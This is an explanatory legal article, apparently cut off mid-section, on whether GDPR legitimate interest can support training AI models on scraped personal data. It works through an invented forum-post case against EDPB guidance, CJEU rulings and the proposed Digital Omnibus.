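# Legitimate interest as the legal basis for training AI models on scraped personal data

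## Why training on scraped data needs a legal basis

Legitimate interest is one of six legal grounds for using information about people under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Developers of large AI models rely on it heavily. They train their models on text and images copied in bulk from the web, much of which concerns identifiable people. In most cases the developers have had no dealings with these people and do not know who they are.

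The law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. Processing covers nearly anything an organisation can do with that data, including collecting, storing, altering, consulting, using and erasing it. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data and is responsible for the result, while a processor only carries out a controller's instructions. A controller needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6 for anything it does with personal data.

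The GDPR can apply to AI developers outside the EU. It covers processing carried out in the context of the activities of an organisation's EU establishment, wherever the processing takes place. It also applies to organisations with no establishment there, if the processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU or to monitoring their behaviour there.

### From forum post to trained model

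In an invented case, Anna Kowalska of Kraków posts under her own name on a public forum for amateur cyclists. She asks which saddle will suit her after a back operation, mentions that her neighbour Piotr Nowak rebuilt the bicycle, and leaves a phone number for anyone with a saddle to sell. Some years later, a company needs text to build a chatbot.

Developers usually collect training data by web scraping, in which automated tools extract and store information from public web pages. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where Europe's national privacy regulators agree common positions, divides the process into four steps in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026).

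The company first sets its collection criteria. It can target the crawl, for instance at pages in Polish, or it can give the crawler a starting list and let it follow every link it finds. An open-ended crawl can spread from a short list to a large part of the internet, and the EDPB warns that the company may then have little idea whose data it holds. One of the links leads to the cycling forum. The company has not yet collected Anna's data, but its criteria determine whether it will. It would not have collected her post if it had excluded the forum, or if the forum's operator had listed the forum as off limits in a robots.txt file (a plain text file with instructions for crawlers) and the company had respected that.

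Next, the crawler requests the page and saves a copy to the company's storage. From this moment the company is processing personal data. It holds a name, a phone number, a fact about Anna's health (one of the special categories of data, which the law protects more strictly) and a fact about Piotr Nowak, who never posted anything. Even if a nickname replaced Anna's name, the data would still be personal if someone could trace it to her by means they are reasonably likely to use.

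During cleaning, software removes the page's formatting code, puts dates into one format and deletes duplicate copies of the thread. A filter that looks for patterns of digits may catch the phone number and delete it, which is also processing. The filter misses the name "Anna Kowalska" because it contains no digits.

In the last of the EDPB's steps, structuring and storing, the company discards low-quality pages and converts the rest into a training set. It may also replace names with placeholders at this point, which is called pseudonymisation. This reduces the risk to Anna, but the law still applies to her post as long as further information could link the placeholder back to her. An acquaintance may be able to recognise her from her back operation, town and cycling club alone.

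The next step is training, in which a program runs through the dataset and adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, until the model predicts the data well. Anna's post contributes to these adjustments along with the rest of the dataset, and using it this way is also processing. It is harder to say what information about her remains in the finished model. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and leaves regulators to decide for each model whether anyone could extract it.

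The legal basis matters most at the beginning because personal data, as the EDPB acknowledges, cannot easily be deleted from a model after training. A company can delete a forum post from its files in seconds, but if it discovers after training that it never had a legal basis, it has no cheap way to fix the problem.

If the chatbot company hires a scraping firm and gives it documented instructions about sources and types of data, the chatbot company will generally be the controller and the scraping firm its processor. If it instead uses a dataset that someone else has already scraped, the EDPB in principle treats the two as separate controllers, with the scraper responsible for collecting Anna's post and the chatbot company for training on it. Each then needs its own legal basis, so buying the data does not give a developer one. Two companies that plan a model together and jointly choose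 what to scrape share the responsibility.

### Public data is still personal data

The GDPR covers Anna's post even though anyone with a browser could read it. It defines personal data as "any information" about an identifiable person and makes no exception for published information. Article 2 excludes some processing, such as a private person's household activities and the work of the police, but it does not exclude the processing of publicly available data. Article 14 also requires a controller that gets data from somewhere other than the data subject to disclose the source and state whether it was publicly accessible, a duty that would make little sense if the GDPR did not apply to data from public sources.

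Publicity matters at a later stage of the analysis. It affects what Anna could reasonably expect others to do with her post, which counts when her interests are weighed against the developer's. It can also help a developer rely on one of the exceptions for special category data, which covers information the data subject has "manifestly made public". But the EDPB notes that public accessibility alone does not show that the person meant to publish the information, and Piotr Nowak certainly did not mean to.

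### Six legal bases, one of them usable

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases, and the EDPB holds that none ranks above the others. A developer may choose any that fits, but for scraped data it is hard to find one other than legitimate interest.

Consent has strict conditions. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the data subject must signal it by a clear act. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. The controller must be able to prove that it obtained consent and must make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. A scraper has no contact with Anna. It would have to collect and read her post to find out whom to ask, so it would already be processing her data before it could ask for consent. It would have to do the same for every other person in the crawl. The EDPB concludes that consent is most probably not available for scraping. It adds that people do not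 consent to scraping for a particular purpose by putting something on an open web page, and that a site's lack of a robots.txt file does not count as consent from the people whose data appears there.

Even if a developer could collect consent at scale, withdrawal would be a problem. Under Article 7, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, but it ends the basis for further processing, and a developer cannot easily remove one person's contribution from a trained model.

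Contract also fails as a legal basis. It covers processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the data subject, or to take steps the data subject has requested before entering one. Anna may have accepted the forum's terms of use, but she has no contract with the chatbot company, and a contract between that company and the forum would not make her a party to it.

Three of the remaining bases concern situations far from a commercial crawl:

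- A legal obligation must come from EU or national law, and a private developer has none that compels it to scrape forums.
- Vital interests means protecting someone's life, as in a medical emergency or an epidemic.
- The public-interest basis covers tasks that EU or national law lays down, including the exercise of official authority. A university or a state laboratory might try to use it; a company building a product has no such mandate.

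The remaining basis is Article 6(1)(f), which permits processing that is necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the data subject's interests or fundamental rights override them, with particular care where the data subject is a child. The developer does not need Anna's consent, but it must pass a three-step test, showing that the interest is legitimate, that the processing is necessary for it, and that Anna's interests or rights do not override it. Anna also gains a right to object. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, which is one reason the argument over scraping is mostly about private companies.

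Recital 47, part of the explanatory preamble to the GDPR, gives two examples of people whose data an organisation might process on the basis of legitimate interest, its clients and its employees. These people know the organisation and can guess what it does with their data. A scraper has no such relationship with the author of a forum post. The EDPB accepts that private developers can rely on legitimate interest without one, but its absence counts against them in the balancing step.

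A controller with a legal basis must also follow the principles in Article 5, which apply whichever basis it chooses. It must have a specified purpose, collect no more data than that purpose needs, keep the data accurate and secure, and delete it when it is no longer needed. It must also be able to demonstrate that it does all this, which is difficult for a company that does not know exactly what its crawler collected. The EDPB reads the requirement to collect no more than necessary as allowing very large training sets but forbidding the inclusion of personal data that the model does not need.

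### A company's own users and everyone else

Much of the dispute depends on where the data came from. The EDPB uses "first-party data" for what a controller has collected from the data subjects, and "third-party data" for what it has obtained elsewhere, from a data broker or by scraping. The same text can be both, depending on the controller. Anna's post is first-party data for the forum's operator and third-party data for the chatbot company.

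A social network that trains on its members' posts can notify each member and put an objection form in the account settings. It also has a contract with them, but to use that as its legal basis it would have to show that training a model is necessary to perform the contract. A scraper usually has no contact details for the people whose data it collects. Large platforms can train on both their own users' posts and text from the wider web, and legitimate interest may be easier to defend for the posts than for the scraped text.

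### Who decides

Every EU country has at least one independent supervisory authority that investigates complaints and enforces the GDPR. Examples are the Garante in Italy, the CNIL in France and the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in Ireland. Anna can complain to the authority in Poland, where she lives.

Under the "one-stop-shop" rule in Article 56, a company that operates across several countries has one lead authority, that of the country where it has its main establishment in the EU. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU, unless another EU office makes the decisions about data and has the power to carry them out. If the chatbot company has its European headquarters in Dublin, the DPC leads on Anna's complaint. The EDPB has guidelines on identifying the lead authority, which update a 2017 text to clarify what counts as a main establishment.

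The lead authority assesses cross-border processing in cooperation with the other authorities concerned, which here would include Poland's. The EDPB (2022) describes this general rule in internal guidance on local cases. The DPC sends the other authorities a draft decision, and they have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If none of them objects, the draft binds all the authorities. If the DPC rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB, which settles it by a two-thirds majority in a decision that binds the authorities involved.

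National authorities can sometimes act without the lead authority. If a case substantially affects people in one country only, the local authority may handle it if the lead declines. In an emergency, any authority concerned can impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national regulator can act by itself. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the Garante acted against it in March 2023.

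The EDPB's documents differ in legal force, though companies and their critics quote them as if they did not. A binding decision settles a particular dispute. Regulators should take "utmost account" of the framework in an opinion on a general question, such as the one on AI models. If a regulator departs from an opinion, another regulator or the European Commission can bring the matter back to the EDPB for a binding decision. Guidelines have no such mechanism. They set out how the regulators collectively read the law, so developers have good reason to follow them, but courts are not bound by them. The scraping guidelines carry even less weight for now because they are a first version, open to public comment until 30 October 2026 (PPC Land, 2026).

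Courts have the final say. Anna can challenge a regulator's decision in the courts of that regulator's country. She can also sue the company directly in the country where she lives, for compensation or other remedies. A national court that is unsure what the GDPR means can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose answer binds courts and regulators throughout the EU.

The maximum fine for processing personal data without a legal basis is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A start-up with €50 million in sales could therefore be fined up to €20 million, and a group with €100 billion up to €4 billion. The maximums are half as high for breaches of more administrative duties, such as keeping records. A developer may fear Article 58 more than a fine, because it lets a regulator order a company to erase data or to limit or stop its processing.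 An order to stop can take a product off a national market.

A new GDPR provision on AI may soon supplement Article 6. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an effort to cut businesses' compliance costs. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position would name legitimate interest in the GDPR as a basis for developing and operating AI, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). In *KI* (2026), the privacy group noyb had already called a leaked draft from the Irish presidency of the Council "digital expropriation". The amendments are not yet law. Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen, who cites *Mehr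 KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Italy's Garante temporarily restricts OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data |
| 4 July 2023 | CJEU rules in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* |
| 23 May 2024 | EDPB adopts the report of its ChatGPT taskforce |
| June 2024 | Meta pauses its plan to train AI on European users' posts |
| 4 September 2024 | Ireland's DPC asks the EDPB for an opinion on AI models |
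| 8 October 2024 | EDPB adopts draft guidelines on legitimate interest |
| 17 December 2024 | EDPB adopts its opinion on AI models |
| December 2024 | Garante announces a €15 million fine against OpenAI |
| May 2025 | Meta starts training on European users' public posts |
| November 2025 | European Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| 7 July 2026 | EDPB adopts draft guidelines on web scraping |
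| Autumn 2026 | noyb reports a leaked Irish presidency proposal on AI training |
| 21 October 2026 | Council of the EU agrees its position on the Digital Omnibus |

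## The three-step test applied to a web crawl

In the summer of 2024, Europe's privacy regulators had no common view of how the three-step test applies to AI training. Ireland's DPC, the lead authority for many of the largest American technology companies, said so when it asked the EDPB for an opinion that September. According to EDRi's *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025), the request followed complaints by noyb against Meta, X and others that had begun to train their models on Europeans' data. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups that includes noyb.

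The DPC asked the EDPB four questions. Two were about how a controller can show that legitimate interest is an appropriate basis, first for building a model and then for running it. The other two were whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, and what the consequences are for a model that was trained unlawfully. The EDPB had eight weeks to answer under Article 64 of the GDPR, and its chair added the six more that the article permits for complex subjects. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December, a few days before the extended deadline. EDRi criticised the haste and complained that some outside groups had better access to the process than others.

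The draft guidelines of July 2026 apply the same test to scraping. They cover private organisations that scrape outside sources to train generative AI, hire someone to do it or obtain a dataset that someone else has scraped. They do not cover what a company does with its own users' data. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and in mid-November the EDPB still listed only version 1.0. In *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expects small clarifications in the final text but no major redesign. The Council's proposed article on AI would name legitimate interest expressly, but until it becomes law a developer must satisfy the current test.

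A developer has to pass all three steps. The EDPB expects the developer to do the assessment before the processing starts, document it and involve its data protection officer if it has one. The developer also bears the burden of proof, and the CJEU narrowly interprets every legal basis that doesn't require consent.

### Step one: the interest

The EDPB uses "purpose" for the specific reason for processing data and "interest" for the broader benefit the company hopes to get from the processing. For the company that copied Anna Kowalska's forum post, the purpose is training a language model and the interest is selling a chatbot. The EDPB asks whether the interest is lawful, whether the company has stated it clearly and precisely, and whether it is real and present rather than speculative.

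Whether commercial gain alone could count as a legitimate interest was disputed until the Court of Justice's judgment in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024). In 2018 the Dutch tennis association, KNLTB, sold its members' details to two sponsors. A sports retailer received names and addresses to post them a leaflet of special offers. The largest gambling provider in the Netherlands received these plus dates of birth, phone numbers and email addresses, which it used for a telephone campaign. The Dutch data protection authority fined the association €525,000, arguing that an interest is legitimate only if the law recognises it as worth protecting, which would exclude most business motives. The association replied that any interest qualifies unless it is contrary to the law.

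The CJEU agreed with the association on that point. It observed that the GDPR does not define "legitimate interest", and that Recital 47 gives direct marketing as an example even though no statute protects it as a value. A commercial interest can therefore qualify if it is lawful. The court left the outcome to the Amsterdam judges but gave them several reasons to doubt that the association would pass the other two steps.

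A chatbot company can thus name profit as its interest, and it may even have to. In separate guidelines on legitimate interest from October 2024, the EDPB wrote that the interest should, as a general rule, relate to the controller's actual activities. EU Law Analysis (2024), a legal blog, takes this to mean that a commercial company may plead only commercial interests. On that reading, a developer cannot pass step one by citing AI's benefits to science or society. Those benefits can still count in the balancing step, where the EDPB lets regulators consider positive effects on people, including better access to information or education.

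"Developing an AI model" is probably too vague. The EDPB's examples of acceptable interests all include a specific use: a conversational assistant, a system that detects fraud, better detection of security threats. The EDPB also tells regulators to expect some detail about the type of model, its expected functions and whether the company intends to sell it. The draft guidelines call for less detail when a developer is building a general-purpose model and has not settled on its uses. They recommend stating the objective of the development, such as whether it is commercial or scientific and whether the model is for internal or external use. "We are building a general-purpose language model to sell to businesses and the public" would probably pass. Since this is only a recommendation, a vaguer statement might also be accepted, but it would hurt the developer later because a regulator can hardly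 weigh a benefit that the company has not described.

The requirement of lawfulness brings other bodies of law into the test. The EDPB mentions AI practices banned by the EU's AI Act and processing that violates intellectual property rights. Its draft guidelines go further. The one text-scraping project they describe as generally acceptable uses only works that are in the public domain or whose owners have not opted out of text and data mining. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), published on the law firm Squire Patton Boggs's blog Privacy World, objects that a privacy regulator cannot decide whether a scraper has infringed someone's copyright. That is a matter for civil courts, which see the licences and the correspondence, and the AI Act puts the EU's AI Office in charge of supervising these opt-outs for general-purpose models. The objection is a good one where infringement is contested,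 but it has less force where a crawler ignored a site's machine-readable opt-out, since a regulator can take note of that without ruling on copyright.

### Step two: necessity

Necessity has two parts. First, the processing must serve the interest, which is easy to show for text used to train a chatbot. Second, the Court of Justice requires the judge to check that the interest cannot reasonably be achieved "just as effectively" by means that restrict people's rights less.

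The tennis association knew its members and could have asked them whether they wanted their details passed on. The court thought this might serve the association equally well while leaving members in control, but it left the decision to the Dutch judges. A scraper cannot ask first, because it does not know whose data it will find. A social network that trains on its members' posts can ask them directly. The EDPB notes that the less intrusive means available may differ between first-party and third-party data. So a platform's direct relationship with its members, which helps it in the balancing step, makes necessity harder to prove.

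For a crawl, most of the argument is about volume. The EDPB considers personal data unnecessary if a model trained without it would serve the purpose. If some personal data is necessary, the amount must be proportionate, and the EDPB writes that narrowing the collection criteria, rather than scraping a wide part of the internet, may be crucial. A chatbot company may well need millions of pages of ordinary conversation, but it would struggle to explain why it needs Anna's phone number.

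The EDPB names pseudonymised and synthetic data as possible alternatives. Synthetic data is artificially generated text or images used in place of real data. Sources differ on how well a substitute must work before a developer has to use it. In a footnote to the opinion, the EDPB quotes Advocate General Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the court, who wrote in a 2008 case about a German register of foreign residents that an alternative need only "perform adequately". The court's more recent wording, "just as effectively", is more favourable to developers, and the draft guidelines follow it.

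The difference between the adviser's standard and the court's could decide a case. A model trained on filtered and synthetic text might make slightly more mistakes in Polish than one trained on the raw crawl. Under the adviser's standard, the developer would have to accept the weaker model if it was good enough, while the court's standard would let the developer keep the raw text if it could prove that the filtered version performed worse. Proving this would require training both versions and comparing them, which usually only the developer can afford to do. Synthetic text also tends to come from another language model that learned from real people's writing, so it may still be necessary to ask whether that earlier model needed their personal data.

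The EDPB accepts that safeguards which make people harder to identify can help meet the necessity test in step two, even if the resulting model is not anonymous. One such safeguard is differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training to limit the influence of any single record on the model. A safeguard the developer needs to pass step two does not count again in step three.

### Step three: the balance

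The third step weighs the developer's interest against the interests of everyone whose data the crawler collected. The first of these is control over one's own data. The EDPB also lists rights under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including private life, data protection and freedom of expression. Freedom of expression could be affected even on a cycling forum, since the EDPB is concerned that people who feel watched may censor themselves. It adds that a model connected to a search tool might identify someone who meant to post anonymously.

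The effect on people depends partly on the kind of data and partly on the scale and method of collection. Financial and location data can cause serious harm even though neither is a special category, and data about children weighs more heavily. The EDPB considers that scraping without enough safeguards can affect people significantly because it indiscriminately gathers so much data about so many people. Pages also tend to stay online, so one crawl can cover many years of a person's life. Regulators should then ask how likely each harm is, given the precautions the developer has taken.

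The CJEU has come close to this question once, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). According to *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a case record kept by the EU's fundamental rights agency, the case began as a competition dispute. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, challenged the terms under which Facebook collected data about its users, including what they did on other websites and apps, and linked it to their accounts. Meta's justifications included "product improvement". The court did not rule this out as a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could override users' interests, given the scale of the processing, its significant impact and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it. It was particularly doubtful where the user was a child.

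Training an AI model is a way of improving a product, and a crawl is at least as large as Facebook's processing. A developer's one good answer is that Facebook was adding to a profile of each named user, while a company training a language model has no interest in Anna in particular. That difference reduces the impact on her but does not change the scale of the processing or her expectations. The EDPB cites the passage in a footnote about expectations but draws no conclusion from it about scraping.

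#### What Anna could expect

Recital 47 of the GDPR calls for an assessment of whether a person could reasonably expect the processing "at the time and in the context of the collection" of the data. In the tennis case, the Court of Justice told the Dutch judges to give particular importance to whether someone joining a tennis club could expect the national association to sell their phone number to a gambling company.

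To assess whether people would reasonably expect their data to be scraped, the EDPB looks at the source website, its privacy settings, any link between the person and the developer, and whether the person knows that the data is online. The EDPB holds that a company can fulfil every duty to inform people and still do something they would not reasonably expect, although a failure to inform them counts against it.

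In its draft guidelines, the EDPB accepts that people may have learned from the past few years of generative AI that others collect and reuse what they post. As a rule of thumb, those who make their data visible to everyone themselves are more likely to expect this, but they cannot always expect it from every company, for every purpose and for every kind of data. For example, users can reasonably expect developers to scrape their posts for AI if the platform is freely accessible, does not prohibit scraping and tells them it may happen, but not if the platform blocks crawlers and states that it does not allow AI training on users' data.

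Like most old forums, Anna's falls between the two. It does not forbid scraping and has never warned anyone about it. Anna wrote her post years before chatbots were in common use, but the EDPB does not list a post's age among the factors relevant to expectations. Read literally, the recital refers to the time of collection, which for a scraper is the day of the crawl. Anna's expectations would then depend on what people generally know about AI in that year, even if she has forgotten the post exists. That reading benefits developers, because the more they scrape, the more the public comes to expect it. A regulator could equally ask what Anna expected when she posted, and would get a very different answer for anything written before about 2020.

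#### Robots.txt, CAPTCHAs and login walls

Besides robots.txt files, website operators can keep crawlers out with CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to be solvable only by humans, and login walls, which hide pages from anyone without an account. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB listed respect for robots.txt as a factor that could count in a developer's favour in the balancing test. Its 2026 draft instead lists leaving out sites that clearly oppose scraping, whether by robots.txt or CAPTCHA, under data minimisation, which the law requires of every controller. If the final text keeps this change, a developer that respects robots.txt will only be meeting a minimum requirement.

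These barriers also affect expectations, because someone who knows that a site turns crawlers away is less likely to expect one to take their posts. The absence of a barrier is one of the facts that help the developer in the EDPB's first example.

The EDPB's position on logins is less clear. It includes authentication among the barriers that a developer must respect, but also lists excluding pages behind a login as a mitigating measure. A developer that avoids these pages therefore cannot be sure whether doing so counts as mitigation. If it does scrape them, it will find it hard to argue that members expected this.

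In *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, Sally-Anne Hinfey, legal chief of the scraping-tools company Zyte, criticises the reliance on robots.txt. She questions how far a file written for robots can represent a person's wishes, and she predicts that treating it as a legal barrier will disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. Zyte has a commercial stake, but her first point is sound. The forum's operator writes the file, often for reasons unrelated to privacy, such as reducing server load, and Anna may never have heard of it. The EDPB partly allows for this by making the barrier's effect on data subjects' expectations depend on what they know about it. It does not apply that condition when it treats respect for robots.txt as part of data minimisation.

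### Measures that can tip the balance

If the interests of the people in the dataset outweigh the developer's, the developer can still add mitigating measures and weigh again, but the EDPB says these measures must go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The balancing step concerns the harm that remains after the developer has complied with the rest of the law. The CJEU held in the tennis case that a legitimate interest can justify processing only if the controller also meets its other obligations. A developer that deleted phone numbers to satisfy data minimisation, and then cited the deletion to outweigh Anna's interests, would be counting the same safeguard twice.

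It is often hard to tell whether a measure is a legal duty or an extra safeguard. The EDPB warns that some of the measures it lists may be compulsory in a particular case. The table sorts the main examples from the opinion and the draft guidelines.

| Area | Already required | Can count as a mitigating measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Leaving out sites that mostly hold unneeded personal data, such as networks used mainly by minors, and sites that clearly refuse scraping | Leaving out publications that could expose someone to abuse or violence, and pages whose subjects do not realise that outsiders can read them |
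| Timing | Deleting data the purpose no longer needs | Limiting the crawl to certain periods; waiting between collection and training so that people can act |
| Identifiers | Filtering out data with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers; pseudonymising where feasible | Replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, where minimisation does not already call for it |
| Information | A public notice with the content Article 14 prescribes | Media campaigns, an updated list of scraped sites, annual transparency reports |
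| Objection | Stopping when someone objects because of their particular situation, unless compelling grounds override | An opt-out that needs no reasons and is available before collection |
| Erasure | Deletion on the grounds in Article 17 | Deletion on request where none of those grounds applies; a channel for reporting memorised data |
| Memorisation | Protection against extraction if the crawl may have picked up special category data | Removing duplicates from the training set and other steps that make the model less likely to repeat it |

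Opt-outs would probably help someone in Anna's position most, because she can use one without proving anything about her situation, but she has to find out about it in time. The EDPB also suggests that regulators consider whether a developer has published its balancing test. Publishing it would at least let outsiders check the reasoning.

For models already in use, the EDPB adds output filters, which stop a system from displaying personal data. Privacy World argues that these should not count at all because the data stays in the model's parameters, so a balancing test that credits them measures the controller's effort instead of the effect on people.

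The argument is right about control, because Anna did not want a company to train on her post and a filter does not change that. It is also right about models that anyone can download, because users can remove the filter. The EDPB concedes that measures on a model's outputs may not reduce the risk of direct extraction. But disclosure is a separate harm. If a stranger asks the chatbot about Anna Kowalska's health and the filter blocks the answer, she is better off than without it. Regulators could give filters credit only for the disclosures they prevent, but they would need the developer's test results to count them. The EDPB lists filters among the measures for running a model, so they have little bearing on whether the collection was lawful.

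### One crawl, without and with safeguards

In the simplest version of the invented case, the chatbot company gives its crawler a few thousand starting addresses and sets it to follow every link. The cycling forum has no robots.txt file, no login and no terms about AI. The crawler copies the whole forum, including Anna's request for a saddle after her back operation, her phone number and her remark that Piotr Nowak rebuilt the bicycle. The company trains on everything and takes no precautions.

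The company passes step one if it states that it is building a chatbot to sell. It probably fails step two, because it never considered a narrower crawl and so cannot show that a less intrusive one would have worked less well, and because a chatbot does not need Anna's phone number. Even if a regulator accepted step two, the company would still fail step three. In a closely similar example from the EDPB, an organisation that collects public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator, without protecting the data or limiting misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest.

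Suppose the company starts again. It restricts the crawl to the topics and languages it needs, and skips sites for minors, sites that refuse crawlers, and anything behind a login. The forum still meets these criteria. Software deletes phone numbers and replaces names with placeholders, and the company removes duplicate threads so that the model is less likely to memorise them. It publishes a searchable list of the sites it has scraped, lets people opt out without giving a reason, and waits three months before training.

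The result changes first at step two. The company can now explain why it wants this text and what it has done to remove the rest. It can argue that people talk about their lives when they talk about bicycles, and that a chatbot trained on text that never mentions people would handle ordinary conversation badly. A regulator would probably accept that, though it might ask for evidence.

At step three, the result changes from a clear failure to an open question. The crawl comes close to the EDPB's example of a text model that would generally pass, with safeguards against memorisation, help with data subjects' rights and published sources. But the developer in that example uses only content that the data subjects have manifestly made public. Piotr never posted anything, so a single sentence about him takes the crawl outside the example. Almost any forum contains such sentences, so few real crawls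 could match the example fully. The crawl could still be lawful, but the company cannot rely on the one outcome that the EDPB has indicated in advance. Whatever the result of the balancing test, the company also needs an exception under Article 9 to process the information about Anna's back operation.

The remaining interference with Piotr is small. A placeholder has replaced his name, but a neighbour could still recognise him, and he is unlikely to hear of the opt-out. A company's interest in selling a chatbot has to be weighed against this, and no rule fixes how much weight each gets. It is also unclear whether a regulator should compare the company's interest with Piotr's loss alone or with the combined losses of the millions of people in his position. The EDPB treats a large number of data subjects as an aggravating factor, which points towards adding up the losses. A developer would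 reply that the benefits to its users should then be added up too.

The company also cannot demonstrate how small the interference is, because it does not know everything its crawler collected. It can show its criteria, filters and deletion logs. Privacy World concludes that complying mostly means keeping "a defensible record of diligence", and much less proving that the intrusion on people is smaller. It also criticizes the EDPB for imposing duties on crawlers as if they knew the contents in advance. The conclusion about records fits the second crawl well, but that crawl also reduced the interference, because Anna's number is gone from the dataset and the company never collected the posts on sites it excluded.

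### Complaints from both sides

The room that the opinion leaves for judgement has drawn complaints from opposing sides. EDRi compares the opinion to a Rorschach test, in which everyone sees what they want to see, and fears that its ambiguities leave companies room to evade the law. It also thinks that the focus on legitimate interest let developers avoid asking for consent. *EU data watchdog sets terms for AI model's legitimate use* (Armangau, 2024) reported that, when the opinion came out, EDRi's policy adviser Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal warned that the discretion left to national authorities could lead to inconsistent enforcement. It also reported that the CCIA, a trade association of large technology companies, welcomed the opinion but asked for more legal clarity.

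Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises developers, describes the same openness in *Ifs, Bots and Maybes*. Asked whether legitimate interest can support the development of a model, it answers "Yes — in principle", and finds that the EDPB reaches this position through a series of qualifiers. The legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz is harsher. In *The EDPB’s AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform*, he argues that the EDPB offers a long list of measures to try without guaranteeing that any of them will be enough. Companies then risk very large fines for conduct they could not have known was unlawful, he says, and may decide to launch elsewhere. The journal article *AI at Risk in the EU* notes that Meta got a quick answer in the United Kingdom under much the same law, while the EDPB took months over an opinion that each national authority must still interpret.

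EDRi expects regulators to use their discretion leniently, and Barczentewicz expects them to use it harshly. Both could be right, in different countries or at different times, and only actual decisions can show which. The draft guidelines have reduced the uncertainty a little, because developers now know that a crawl without safeguards fails the test. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU guidance helps clarify AI web scraping requirements*, thinks the draft provides "some important guidance" but leaves questions unanswered. The American privacy group EPIC urged the EDPB to go further in its response to the consultation.

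Barczentewicz would like regulators to adopt safe harbours, meaning public promises not to act against companies that meet set conditions. Safe harbours would help developers plan, and the EDPB's example of an acceptable text model already resembles one, though it includes no such promise. But the CJEU has held that the balance depends in principle on the specific circumstances of each case, and a regulator's promise would not bind a court. Anna or Piotr could still sue the company, and a judge would have to weigh their interests afresh.

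## Sensitive data that a crawl cannot avoid

A developer that passes the three-step test has a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, but its crawl may still be unlawful because Article 9 separately prohibits processing special category data. This covers data that reveals a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The prohibition has ten exceptions, and legitimate interest is not one of them. A developer that scrapes such data therefore needs both an Article 6 basis and an Article 9 exception, as the EDPB confirms in its draft guidelines on scraping. Breaching Article 9 carries the same maximum fine as having no legal basis.

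Any large crawl of the public web will pick up data of this kind. On the cycling forum, Anna Kowalska has already mentioned her back operation. Suppose another member, Tomasz, replies that Piotr Nowak won't be rebuilding any more bicycles because he has multiple sclerosis. When the chatbot company's crawler copies the whole thread, the company holds health data about two people. Piotr didn't post his own diagnosis and may never learn that it is online.

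### What counts as sensitive

The CJEU read Article 9 broadly in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a dispute over Facebook's collection of data on its users' activity on other websites. It held that the prohibition applies if the data can reveal sensitive information about the user or anyone else. A record of visits to certain sites can be enough, even if the visitor typed nothing. The prohibition applies even if the information is wrong or the company did not want it.

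So Tomasz's post contains special category data about Piotr even if it repeats a false rumour. The company's lack of interest in Piotr's health helped it a little in the balancing step but does not help here.

JD Supra's *CJEU Advocate General issues opinion* reports that Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, the court's adviser in the case, had also doubted whether one can always distinguish a person who is merely interested in a subject from one who belongs to the category. On that approach, much ordinary writing becomes sensitive. A named person's thanks to the staff of a dialysis unit reveals something about health, and a list of helpers at a parish fair reveals something about religion. The court left the German judges to check whether Facebook's data revealed such things, and it did not specify how strong an inference has to be.

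A second passage of the judgment, on datasets that mix sensitive and ordinary data, is more dangerous for developers. The CJEU held that if a company collects such a set "en bloc" and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item that no exception covers. Applied literally to a crawl, this would mean that one sentence about Piotr's illness makes it unlawful to collect the entire thread, and perhaps everything else the crawler fetched with it.

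A developer can argue that the court was dealing with a company that linked browsing data to named accounts, so that a sensitive item became part of somebody's profile. That difference is real, but the court's wording is not limited to profiles. A developer can also argue that web pages are separate items and a filter can drop the sensitive ones, but no filter catches everything.

### Trying the exceptions on a forum thread

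Explicit consent is as impractical for a crawl as ordinary consent. The CJEU said much the same about search engines in *GC and Others* (2019), finding it "scarcely conceivable" that an operator would seek people's express consent before indexing pages about them (judgment text in IPPT, *GC v Google*, 2019).

The most useful exception for a scraper covers data that the data subject has "manifestly made public". In the Facebook case, the CJEU read this strictly, requiring that the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. If a site has privacy settings, the user must have chosen, with full knowledge of the facts, to show the data to an unlimited number of people. If it has none, the user must have explicitly agreed to that visibility after the site expressly informed them of it.

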